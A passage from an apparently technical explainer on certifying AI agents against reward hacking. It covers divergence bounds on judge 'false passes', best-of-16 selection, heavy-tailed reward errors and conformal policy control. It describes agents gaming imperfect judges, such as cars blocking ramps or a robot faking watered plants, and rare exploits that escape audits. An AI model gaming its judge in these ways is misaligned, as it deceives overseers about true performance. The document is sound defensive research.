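All three are zero when the policies are identical. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of answers, so it never exceeds 1. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's answers, measured in nats. Chi-square divergence is the average of the ratio itself over the new policy's answers, minus 1. Without the logarithm, it grows far more when the new policy gives answers that were very rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives an answer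 once in a billion attempts and the new policy gives it once in a thousand, that answer adds 0.014 nats to the KL divergence and 1,000 to the chi-square divergence.

### Three limits on the growth of false passes

Pinsker's bound uses the KL divergence. Suppose the judge's error, its score minus the true reward, always lies in a range of width $M$. Shifting probability between answers can then change the average error by at most $M$ times the total variation. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so

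$$g(\pi)\le g(\pi_0)+M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}.$$

Wahi uses Pinsker's inequality to limit how much a judge's overestimate can grow. For false passes, the range is 1. When the KL divergence is 2 nats or more, the square root is at least 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any increase in false passes, even from none of the answers to all of them.

The chi-square bound also uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the judge's error under the reference policy. Since $w-1$ averages zero under that policy, subtracting the old gap from $Z$ changes nothing:

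$$g(\pi)-g(\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_0\big[(w-1)(Z-g(\pi_0))\big]\le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the factors' root-mean-squares. For false passes, $\sigma$ is $\sqrt{g(\pi_0)(1-g(\pi_0))}$, which is small when false passes are rare.

The simplest limit is a cap on the likelihood ratio. If no answer is more than $\beta$ times as likely as before, then neither are false passes as a group:

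$$g(\pi)\le \beta\,g(\pi_0).$$

In the invented run, 65% of the reference policy's answers are correct, 5% are false passes, and the judge rejects the remaining 30%. At checkpoint A, the shares are 78%, 12% and 10%. The smallest change that could produce these shares would make every correct answer 1.2 times as likely, every false pass 2.4 times as likely and every rejected answer a third as likely. The table gives the limits that this kind of change would imply if the developers knew the reference policy's 5% exactly.

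| Invented run, smallest possible change | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.26 | 2.15 |
| True gap | 12% | 36% |
| Limit from the ratio cap | 12% | 36% |
| Limit from chi-square | 16% | 37% |
| Limit from Pinsker | 31% | 59% |

For policy A, the chi-square limit of 16 points would mean that at least 74% of its answers are correct. That would be enough to show that A beats the reference policy without any labels from A.

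Real training also changes the agent's wording, which increases the divergences even when it doesn't affect correctness. The increase grows with the length of the answer. KL divergence adds up over the words, so an average of 0.004 nats per word comes to 2 nats in a 500-word answer. Chi-square divergence compounds, so if the choice of each word had a divergence of 0.05, independently of the other words, a 100-word answer would have a divergence of $1.05^{100}-1$, or about 130. The chi-square bound would then be useless even with a false-pass rate of 1%.

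### Best-of-16 selection

The developers can calculate the distances exactly for best-of-$n$ selection, a common procedure that draws $n$ answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest judge score. This procedure exploits the judge's errors without any training.

Suppose the judge gives numerical scores with no ties, and let $u$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. A single draw is equally likely to have any value of $u$, while the best of $n$ draws has probability density $nu^{n-1}$. This density is also the likelihood ratio, so the ratio is never above $n$. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the divergences:

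$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},\qquad \chi^2=\frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling with $n=16$, the KL formula, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives 1.84 nats, and the corresponding chi-squared formula gives 7.26. Mroueh shows that the KL formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each answer has its own score, and that it is an upper bound under weaker conditions. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact KL divergence when the reference policy has only a few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, while the formula keeps growing with $n$.

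Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are false passes. In the worst case, the judge scores all of them above every other answer, so the system delivers a false pass whenever any of the 16 draws is a false pass. This happens with probability $1-0.99^{16}$, or 14.9%. If false passes are more common on some prompts than on others, the probability can only be lower. The table compares this worst case with the limits, and repeats the comparison for the 5% rate in the invented run.

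| Share of false passes after best-of-16 | 1% under the reference policy | 5% under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 14.9% | 56% |
| Limit from the ratio cap | 16% | 80% |
| Limit from chi-square | 28% | 64% |
| Limit from KL, two outcomes | 55% | 78% |
| Limit from Pinsker | 97% | none |

The ratio cap treats every false pass as if it had become 16 times as likely. This is nearly true when the false passes are the top 1% of answers, but much less accurate when they are the top 5%, where the chi-square bound is tighter.

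Much of the slack in Pinsker's bound comes from Pinsker's inequality, not the KL divergence itself. Sorting answers into false passes and everything else cannot increase the KL divergence, so the binary KL divergence between the new false-pass rate and the old one is at most the KL divergence between the policies. This uses the same formula as the KL bound for audits and gives the two-outcome limit in the table. At 1%, it lowers the KL limit from 97% to 55%, which is still much weaker than the ratio cap.

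In practice the developers know the reference rate only through an audit. A clean audit of 299 reference answers shows, with 95% confidence, that the reference rate is at most 1% and the rate after best-of-16 is at most 16%. To show that the rate after selection is below 1%, they would need 4,792 clean reference answers, compared with 299 clean answers if they audited the selected answers directly. But one audit of the reference policy covers every policy within the cap. Only one statistical claim can fail, so the developers do not have to divide the permitted error among checkpoints, and they may choose among those checkpoints however they like.

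Limiting a policy's KL divergence from the reference also limits how much optimization can help. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) apply Pinsker's inequality to the true reward and show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a policy cannot improve on the reference by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. They also study a softer form of selection, which favours high-scoring candidates but doesn't always pick the top one, and find that it helps most when the judge is poor. Choosing the number of candidates is a separate decision about when to stop optimizing.

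### From correlation to a floor on improvement

A limit on false passes gives a floor on true reward only after the developers subtract it from the judge's score. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a floor directly from how well the judge tracks the truth under the reference policy. Let $r$ be the correlation between the judge's score and the true reward on the reference policy's answers. Let $G$ be the rise in the average judge score since the reference policy, and $T$ the rise in the average true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under that policy. Then

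$$T\ge\frac{G-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again. If the judge's score and the true reward are both standardized to mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the judge's score leaves the part of the score that the true reward does not explain. This part has variance $1+r^2-2r\cdot r = 1-r^2$. Its average under the new policy is $G-rT$, which by Cauchy–Schwarz is at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging this inequality gives the floor.

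Suppose the correlation $r$ is 0.8 and the judge's score has risen by one standard deviation. At a chi-square divergence of 2, true reward has risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. This lower bound falls to zero at a divergence of about 2.8, beyond which the agent may have become worse than the reference policy. If the true correlation were 0.7, the bound would guarantee no improvement even at a divergence of 2. Measuring $r$ requires trusted labels, and a certificate would have to allow for sampling error in the estimate.

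Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case over every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the judge:

$$T\ge rG-\sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2-G^2)}.$$

The improvement comes from the term $G^2$. Some of the policy's movement is needed to raise the judge's score, and only the remaining movement can harm true reward without changing the score.

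| Chi-square divergence ($r=0.8$, $G=1$) | Floor from Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

The judge's score can rise by one standard deviation only if the divergence is at least 1. The two floors differ most near that minimum and both reach zero at the same point.

In the invented run, $r$ is 0.89. With the smallest possible change at checkpoint A, Laidlaw and colleagues' floor on the rise in the share of correct answers is 11 points, and the exact worst case is 13, which is the true rise. Both floors vanish if the divergence at A is 0.93 or more, and changes in wording alone could push it that high.

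It may also be impossible to raise the floor above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both the judge's score and the true reward, yet no policy has a positive floor. Developers who optimize the floor can always fall back on the reference policy, whose floor is zero, so they avoid a loss but aren't assured of a gain.

### Why limits on single actions are not enough

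When a model gives one answer to one prompt, comparing the probabilities of answers captures the whole difference between two policies. An agent that acts repeatedly also changes the situations it will face later, so Laidlaw and colleagues measure the divergence between occupancy measures, and their floor holds for this divergence. An occupancy measure gives the share of time an agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting less.

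A limit on the average change in the agent's choices within each state gives no such floor. To prove this, Laidlaw and colleagues build an environment with a good state, a bad state and a one-way door between them. The judge scores the bad state above the good one, but it scores enough other states correctly to keep its overall correlation with the true reward. If the reference policy goes through the door with probability 0.1% at each step and the new policy does so with probability 0.2%, the choice at each step hardly changes. Over a long run, however, the good state's share of the time spent in these two states falls from a half to a third. The judge's score rises and the true reward falls. For any penalty based on such single-action divergences, Laidlaw and colleagues can make the run long enough that the gain in the judge's score exceeds the penalty.

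They compared the two kinds of limit in five environments, each with a judge that is reasonable under the reference policy:

- In a traffic simulator, the judge rewards average speed, but the true goal is short commutes. Trained without a limit, the controlled cars block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the judge ignores the political cost of restrictions.
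- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the judge gives priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In chatbot training, a small reward model is the judge and a larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but the judge also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using chi-square penalties. Higher is better.

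| Environment | Reference policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as actions |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 |

Without a limit, every agent performed far worse than its reference policy. Limits on actions prevented this collapse but brought no improvement in the pandemic and glucose environments. In the glucose simulator, an agent could give slightly less insulin at each step and still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The chatbot answers each prompt once, so the two limits are the same for it, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools.

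These results show that the penalty can work, but they do not certify any of the agents. Laidlaw and colleagues report the best penalty strength for each method, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. They also had to estimate the occupancy ratios with a neural network trained to tell the two policies apart. Liu and colleagues found that this network had been trained too little, so some agents still spent time in situations the reference policy never reached. More thorough training reduced that time. Liu and colleagues also prove that the error of such an estimate shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

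Liu and colleagues also trained agents directly on their worst-case floor. As expected, these agents had the best worst-case scores, and they were competitive on the true reward. A floor of this kind does not limit the harm from behaviour that is absent from the reference policy, because the correlation was never measured for such behaviour.

### The cost of trusting the judge within a limit

A developer may also want to know how much true reward is lost by choosing the policy with the highest judge score. Wang proves a limit on this loss, which the theorem calls the Goodhart gap. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the judge's error under the reference policy, and consider every policy whose chi-square divergence from it is at most $C$. The policy with the highest judge score in this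 set has a true reward within

$$2\sigma\sqrt{C}$$

of the best policy in the set. The factor of 2 appears because the judge may overrate the chosen policy by $\sigma\sqrt{C}$ and underrate the best one by the same amount, relative to the reference.

Wang also shows that no cleverer use of the judge can do much better. When $\sigma\sqrt{1+C}$ is at most one half, there are two worlds in which every policy produces the same observations and judge scores, and two policies within the limit whose order of merit differs between the worlds. A learner that requests no outcome labels and must choose one of the two policies has, in at least one world, an expected loss of at least

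$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{C}}{2\sqrt2},$$

however long it trains. This lower bound grows with $\sigma$ and $C$ in the same way as the upper one and is smaller by a factor of about 5.7.

For the reference policy in the invented run, $\sigma$ is 0.22. With a divergence limit of 0.25, choosing a policy by judge score loses at most 22 points of true reward compared with the best policy within that limit. In a hard case with the same $\sigma$ and limit, any method without outcome labels has an expected loss of at least 3.9 points. Developers who want a smaller loss have to obtain labels, improve the judge or keep the policy closer to the reference.

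### Errors with heavy tails

The KL divergence is the usual measure of distance in language-model training, where developers subtract a multiple of it from the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it gives no protection when the judge's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors become rare more slowly than any exponential function. A policy can then reach any average judge score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true reward.

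Suppose the reference policy's answers have an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion answers. A new policy that produces them once in 100 answers raises the average error by more than 10, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Another policy produces errors above a million once in 100,000 answers. It also raises the average error by more than 10, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats because it gives almost the same answers as the reference policy, except for a rare one with an enormous score.

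Chi-square divergence, however, is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so a limit on it would rule out both. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) builds directly on *Catastrophic Goodhart* here. It considers Rényi divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and, at order 2, the logarithm of one plus the chi-square divergence. It proves that a limit on Rényi divergence prevents unbounded reward inflation for a class of tails that includes some heavier than exponential.

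The catastrophe cannot happen if both the judge's score and the true reward are bounded, because Pinsker's bound then applies. With an error range of 1 and a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats, the average error can grow by at most 1.2 percentage points. A judge that passes or fails each answer, or marks a fixed list of criteria, has bounded scores. Mroueh points out that most learned reward models have unbounded scores, since their last layer can output any number. But bounding the score does not prevent ordinary exploitation. In the best-of-16 example, every error is 0 or 1, and false passes can still rise from 1% to 15%.

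Bounding rewards can also remove important information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose rewards have an upper and lower limit, so it has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A pass-or-fail judge has the same defect when some wrong answers do far more harm than others.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether heavy tails occur in practice by scoring 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models. They also used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring only for those two models, which are now old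 and small, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

Light tails do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. But independence is doubtful, and the result can fail without it. In one of their counterexamples, the judge makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Almost all of the highest scores go to those answers, so true quality stays within one standard deviation of average however high the score rises.

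*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results in which optimization is useful if true quality has a heavier tail than the error, but becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail grows heavier in comparison. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) analyses a case in which the error depends on true quality. Among heavy-tailed errors in that case, those with lighter tails make true quality fall faster as optimization increases, so developers cannot judge the danger from the tails alone.

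### Low average error and high regret

A judge that is almost always right under the reference policy can still lead training to a bad policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) shows that a low average error does not ensure low regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's answers is a false pass, which is too rare for any realistic audit to find. A policy that always gives that kind of answer has a gap of 100 points, at a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats from the reference policy.

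The average error on the audited policy is informative about a new policy only when combined with a limit on the distance between the two. If the likelihood ratio is at most 16, an error rate of one in a million can grow to at most 16 in a million. Wahi makes the practical point that a class of mistakes may be too rare to affect a judge's measured accuracy and still dominate the optimized policy.

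Errors that are already common pose the opposite problem, because a policy can exploit them without moving far from the reference policy. In a numerical example from Wahi with five possible answers, the judge badly overrates a worthless answer that the reference policy gives half the time. Optimizing within a restricted family of policies reduces the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. No answer's probability doubles, so capping the probability ratio at 2 would not have prevented the loss.

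Distance alone also cannot rank policies by how much they exploit the judge. Wahi shows this with three equally likely, equally worthless answers, of which the judge overrates one. A policy that gives the overrated answer 40% of the time has a KL divergence of 0.013 nats and a gap of 40 points. Another policy gives it 15% of the time and has a gap of only 15 points, although its divergence is about 20 times as large, at 0.28 nats. The three bounds limit the worst case at a given distance, and a policy may do much better.

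The distance can be hard to establish because developers can compute the likelihood ratio of any answer they have, but they cannot check every possible answer. For example, a sample of 400 answers from the new policy has a two-in-three chance of missing the earlier answer whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand. If the sample misses it, the estimated chi-square divergence is too low by 1,000. Whether developers fix $\beta$ in advance or choose it from labelled data, a guarantee is safer with a cap on the likelihood ratio that holds by construction. With best-of-16 selection, for instance, no answer can become more than 16 times as likely, whatever scores the judge gives.

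## Setting how far the policy may move with conformal calibration

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits how much more often the new policy can give any answer than the reference policy does. A cap that is too low lets the agent use little of what it has learned, while one that is too high allows more false passes. Conformal calibration uses labelled data to choose such settings. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction replaces a model's single prediction with a set of values that contains the true one with a chosen probability.

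### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any bounded loss that never rises as a threshold gets stricter. In the invented run, suppose the judge also gives each answer a confidence score, and the product delivers only answers that score at least $\lambda$. The loss is 1 if the product delivers a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Raising $\lambda$ can only withhold more answers, so it cannot increase the loss.

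The developers label $n$ answers, which are the calibration data, and compute $\bar{L}_n(\lambda)$, the average loss on those answers at each threshold. Let $B$ be the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ the tolerance. They choose the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar{L}_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The second term counts the next answer as a failure because its label is not yet known. With 199 labels and a tolerance of 5%, the number of failures plus one must be at most 5% of 200, or 10. The developers therefore choose the lowest threshold at which the product would have delivered at most nine wrong answers.

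The expected loss on the next answer is then at most $\alpha$. This bound requires the calibration answers and the next answer to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order. Independent answers from one frozen policy are exchangeable.

To see why the guarantee holds, suppose the developers could see all 200 labels, including the label of the next answer. They would choose the lowest threshold at which at most ten of the 200 answers fail. Because the answers are exchangeable, the next answer is equally likely to be any of the 200, so it is among the failures with probability at most 10/200. In practice, the developers can't see the next label, so they set the threshold as if that answer fails. This makes the real threshold at least as strict as the ideal one, and a stricter threshold cannot increase the loss.

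The last step fails if a stricter threshold can increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then be almost as large as $B$, whatever the tolerance. If a stricter threshold never increases the loss, the method is not much stricter than necessary, because under mild conditions the expected loss is at least $\alpha - 2B/(n+1)$, which is 4% in the example.

### An average over calibration draws

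The 5% is an average over the next answer and the 199 labelled answers that the developers draw. It does not limit the failure rate of the particular threshold they choose. If no two scores are equal and wrong answers are common, the chosen threshold has a true failure rate above 5% in 46% of calibration draws, and above 7.8% in one draw out of 20.

The confidence bounds in earlier sections are high-probability guarantees, which are stronger than the average guarantee from conformal calibration. To promise with 95% confidence that the chosen threshold fails at most 5% of the time, the developers could allow only four delivered wrong answers among the 199, instead of nine. The average guarantee suits a company that calibrates many products and cares about total failures. Developers who calibrate once and rely on the result for a year have more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

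Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 labelled medical images to set a threshold for marking gut polyps, aiming to miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the share after a single calibration could easily exceed 10%. Some of this spread came from testing on only 781 images per split.

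### Why training breaks the recipe

If the developers calibrate on answers from the reference policy and then deploy checkpoint B, the next answer comes from a different distribution. It is no longer exchangeable with the calibration answers, so the threshold can be far too lenient. The same problem arises wherever a model uses old data to choose new cases.

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, studied this problem in protein engineering, where an engineer trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to design a new one. The measured proteins come from a fixed distribution, and their measurements determine the distribution of the new design. The relation between a protein and its measured quality stays the same. They call this feedback covariate shift. In the invented run, the input is a prompt with an answer, and the label is whether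 the answer is correct. The label does not depend on which policy wrote the answer.

Their solution weights each labelled case by its likelihood ratio, so that cases resembling the new designs count for more. An ordinary ratio is not enough because the new distribution depends on the labelled data, so they weight each case using the distribution that the design algorithm would have produced if the new case had replaced it in the training data. With these weights, prediction sets again contain the true value at the chosen rate, whatever model the engineer uses.

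Training has many rounds, and each can influence all the later ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that valid prediction sets exist even with this dependence. In principle, calculating them requires weighting every possible order of the data by its probability. But 20 cases can arrive in 2.4 billion billion orders, and their joint distribution is usually unknown. If an agent chooses each input by a known rule, the unknown part of the distribution cancels out, and considering only the last few rounds makes the calculation practical.

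Coverage is how often the prediction interval contains the true value. In simulated protein design with a neural network, approximations based on the last three or four rounds kept the intended coverage through ten rounds, while standard methods lost it. But some intervals were infinitely wide because the agent had moved too far from the labelled data. Limiting how far the agent could move made the intervals finite without losing coverage.

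### Conformal Policy Control

Those methods apply to a policy that developers have already chosen. Developers also want to use the labels to choose the policy, but the labels then tend to understate the chosen policy's risk, as they do when developers keep the checkpoint with the best audit. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice part of the calibration.

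Their method needs a reference policy whose true failure rate is within the tolerance, labelled outputs from it, and a way to compute the probability that each policy assigns to any output. It makes almost no assumptions about how the developers trained the new policy. The method starts by capping the likelihood ratio at a value $\beta$. If $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the reference policy, the clipped policy is

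$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\bigl(\pi(y\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\bigr).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small $\beta$ gives the reference policy, and a very large one gives the trained policy. The table shows the results for values in between for checkpoint B, again assuming the smallest possible change from the reference policy.

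| Cap $\beta$ | Correct | False passes | Rejected by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 or less (reference policy) | 65% | 5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 7.2% | 5.8% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 71.4% | 23.8% | 4.8% |
| 7.2 or more (checkpoint B) | 60% | 36% | 4% |

With a cap of 1, the clipped policy is better than both policies it combines. Training had made false passes 7.2 times as likely and correct answers slightly less likely, so the cap removes most of the false passes but does not limit correct answers. It also keeps the drop in rejected answers that came from training. Real training mixes these changes with harmless changes in wording, so the cap cannot separate good answers from bad ones this cleanly.

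Rescaling can push the final ratio above $\beta$. With a cap of 2, the probabilities add up to only 0.74, so rescaling makes false passes 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy.

To choose $\beta$, the developers estimate the clipped policy's risk from the labelled reference outputs. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on output $i$, and let $w_i$ be the likelihood ratio of that output under the clipped policy. The next output is unknown, so the method gives it the largest possible loss, $B$, and the largest weight it could have, $w_{\max}$. A value of $\beta$ passes if

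$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\alpha.$$

The developers start with the smallest $\beta$, where the clipped policy equals the reference policy, and increase it until a value fails. They keep the last value that passed. The direction of the search matters because a wrong answer stays wrong whatever the cap is, so the estimated risk may not rise steadily with $\beta$. A search from the top could stop at a large value that passes by luck, even though smaller ones fail.

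The clipped policy cannot be written down in full, because the number of possible answers is too large. The developers can still draw answers from it by rejection sampling. They draw an answer from the trained policy and keep it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\;\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right).$$

If they discard it, they draw again. With checkpoint B and a cap of 1, they would keep 69% of all draws, including every correct answer but only 14% of the false passes. When $\beta$ is small, drawing from the reference policy with a different acceptance rule is more efficient.

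### A worked example

A tolerance of 5% would leave the invented run's reference policy no room to move, since 5% of its answers are already false passes. Suppose instead that the developers have a better reference policy and label 199 of its outputs, of which two are false passes. Suppose also that clipping gives a weight of $\beta$ to both false passes and to the unseen next output, and a weight of 1 to the other 197. The condition becomes

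$$\frac{3\beta}{197+3\beta}\le 0.05,$$

which holds up to $\beta = 3.46$. The developers can let false passes become about three and a half times as likely, relative to other answers. At that value, the two labelled false passes make up 3.4% of the total weight of the labelled outputs, and the allowance for the next output accounts for the rest of the 5%.

The example is simplified in three ways. It has only one round of calibration, so the weights need no adjustment for earlier policies. It assumes that training made every false pass more likely and left the relative probabilities of all other answers unchanged. It leaves out the theorem's stability term.

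If the reference policy's true false-pass rate is 1%, this simplified procedure would give the clipped policy an average false-pass rate of 4.3% over many calibration draws. But about 14% of draws would contain no false passes. In those cases, the procedure would allow a $\beta$ of 10.5, and the clipped policy's false-pass rate would be 9.6%, nearly twice the tolerance.

A high-probability method would be more conservative. Two false passes in 199 give an exact 95% upper limit of 3.1% on the reference rate. To keep the new rate below 5% even if the reference rate were that high, the developers could allow a $\beta$ of only about 1.6.

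### The stability term

Because the developers choose $\beta$ from the data, a lucky calibration sample leads to a larger $\beta$. Conformal risk control keeps its guarantee despite this because it requires that a stricter threshold never increase the loss. Without that requirement, searching from the safe end is not enough to keep the guarantee. For a version of the method in which a threshold changes the loss, Prinster and colleagues construct a case with two calibration points where the average loss is 1.5 times the tolerance.

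Their main result (Theorem 4.6) therefore includes an extra term:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the average relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one calibration case replaces another. With a tolerance of 5% and losses between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 gives a limit of 6.9%, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 gives 14.5%. In the worked example, one fewer false pass would raise the largest permitted $\beta$ from 3.5 to 5.2, and one more would lower it to 2.6. The average change is much smaller than this, because most replacements would swap one correct answer for another and leave $\beta$ unchanged.

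A numerical certificate needs a limit on $\varepsilon$, which the theorem does not supply. For the version with a threshold on the loss, Prinster and colleagues show how to allow for the instability by choosing a lower tolerance in advance, and they note that an analogous result would hold for policies. The theorem also requires the clipped policy to change smoothly with $\beta$. Developers could not check this, but the cap ensures it by construction, since doubling $\beta$ can at most double or halve the probability of any answer.

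### Experiments without a judge

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on three kinds of task. In the one closest to language-model training, a small transformer with 14 million parameters improved sequences of 32 symbols. The task was an artificial problem that imitates protein design, and sequences that break its rules are called infeasible. In each round, they trained the model on feedback from the problem and used the clipped policy to generate new sequences. Without control, more than 80% of the model's outputs were soon infeasible. With control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance, and the sequences still improved.

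Moderate control even produced slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts on infeasible ones. But this happened at tolerances above 60%, which would be far too loose to limit false passes.

In the second kind of task, a model chose which data points to label next from three datasets, about robot arms, aircraft wings and healthcare use. The researchers marked some points as infeasible and set a 20% tolerance for the share of infeasible points chosen. The method stayed within the tolerance while prediction errors fell, and the errors were sometimes lower than without control. The third task was to search for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with forbidden regions. At a tolerance of 40%, the controlled search stayed well below the limit. A standard search method exceeded the limit at all three settings tested and found no better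 points.

They also tested the version with a threshold on the loss, using medical answers by GPT-3.5 Turbo that another model had split into claims. The method removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. A stricter threshold can increase this share by removing a true claim, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. The average share of false claims over 25 random splits was at or below every target, and the method retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This experiment filtered a fixed set of answers and did not train or change a policy.

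None of the experiments trained an agent against a language-model judge. In the sequence task, the test problem determined which outputs were infeasible, so the loss labels were exact.

### Using the method against a judge

If a judge evaluates the outputs, the developers would need human audits to label the losses. If they used the judge's own verdicts, every false pass would count as a success. In the worked example, the largest permitted $\beta$ would then rise from 3.5 to 11.6. Adding more of these labels would make the problem worse, because the allowance for the unseen output would shrink while the false passes still went unrecorded.

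The weights are another source of error. The theorem assumes exact weights, but computing them after several rounds would again require summing over every possible order of the data. Prinster and colleagues instead treat all the earlier outputs as independent draws from a mixture of the past policies. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ from the largest weight in a sample of new outputs, which could miss a rare output with a larger weight. Developers can avoid both approximations in a first round, with calibration data from the reference policy alone. The rescaling factor then cancels out of the condition, and the weights without that factor cannot exceed $\beta$.

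Long answers could make the cap very restrictive. If the trained policy differs from the reference policy by 2 nats of KL divergence, an answer with an average log-ratio is 7.4 times as likely as under the reference policy, perhaps only because of its wording. With a cap of 3.5, rejection sampling would discard more than half of such answers, whether or not they were correct. The clipped policy would still meet the theorem's definition of safety, but it might keep little of what the agent had learned.

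The guarantee applies only to the clipped policy. In the earlier table, checkpoint B itself still gives 36% false passes, however low the cap. A developer who releases B without the rejection step, or trains it further and keeps the old $\beta$, has no guarantee. Deploying the clipped policy also requires keeping the reference model available, because the developer must compute the probability of each answer from B under both models.

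The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. A clipped policy with a 5% false-pass rate overall could have a 50% rate in one subject if that subject made up a tenth of the prompts and the rate were zero elsewhere. If the mix of prompts changes after calibration, the limit may no longer hold, and Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating.

### When deployment changes the data

Sometimes the deployed system itself changes the mix. If a bank automatically approves loans below a certain predicted risk, applicants have a reason to alter whatever the prediction depends on. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to set a decision threshold in such cases. Predictions are "performative" when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict.

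Conformal Policy Control can calculate how the distribution of answers changes, because the developers know both policies. The bank does not know how applicants will respond, so Li and colleagues assume a limit on the response. They measure it by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which one would have to shift the losses in one distribution to obtain the other. Their sensitivity assumption is that changing the deployed threshold from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$ moves the distribution of losses by at most

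$$\gamma\,|\lambda_1-\lambda_2|.$$

The bank starts with a threshold so strict that the loss is zero, such as sending every application to a human reviewer. It collects labelled cases under the current threshold $\lambda_{t-1}$ and then moves to the least strict threshold $\lambda$ for which

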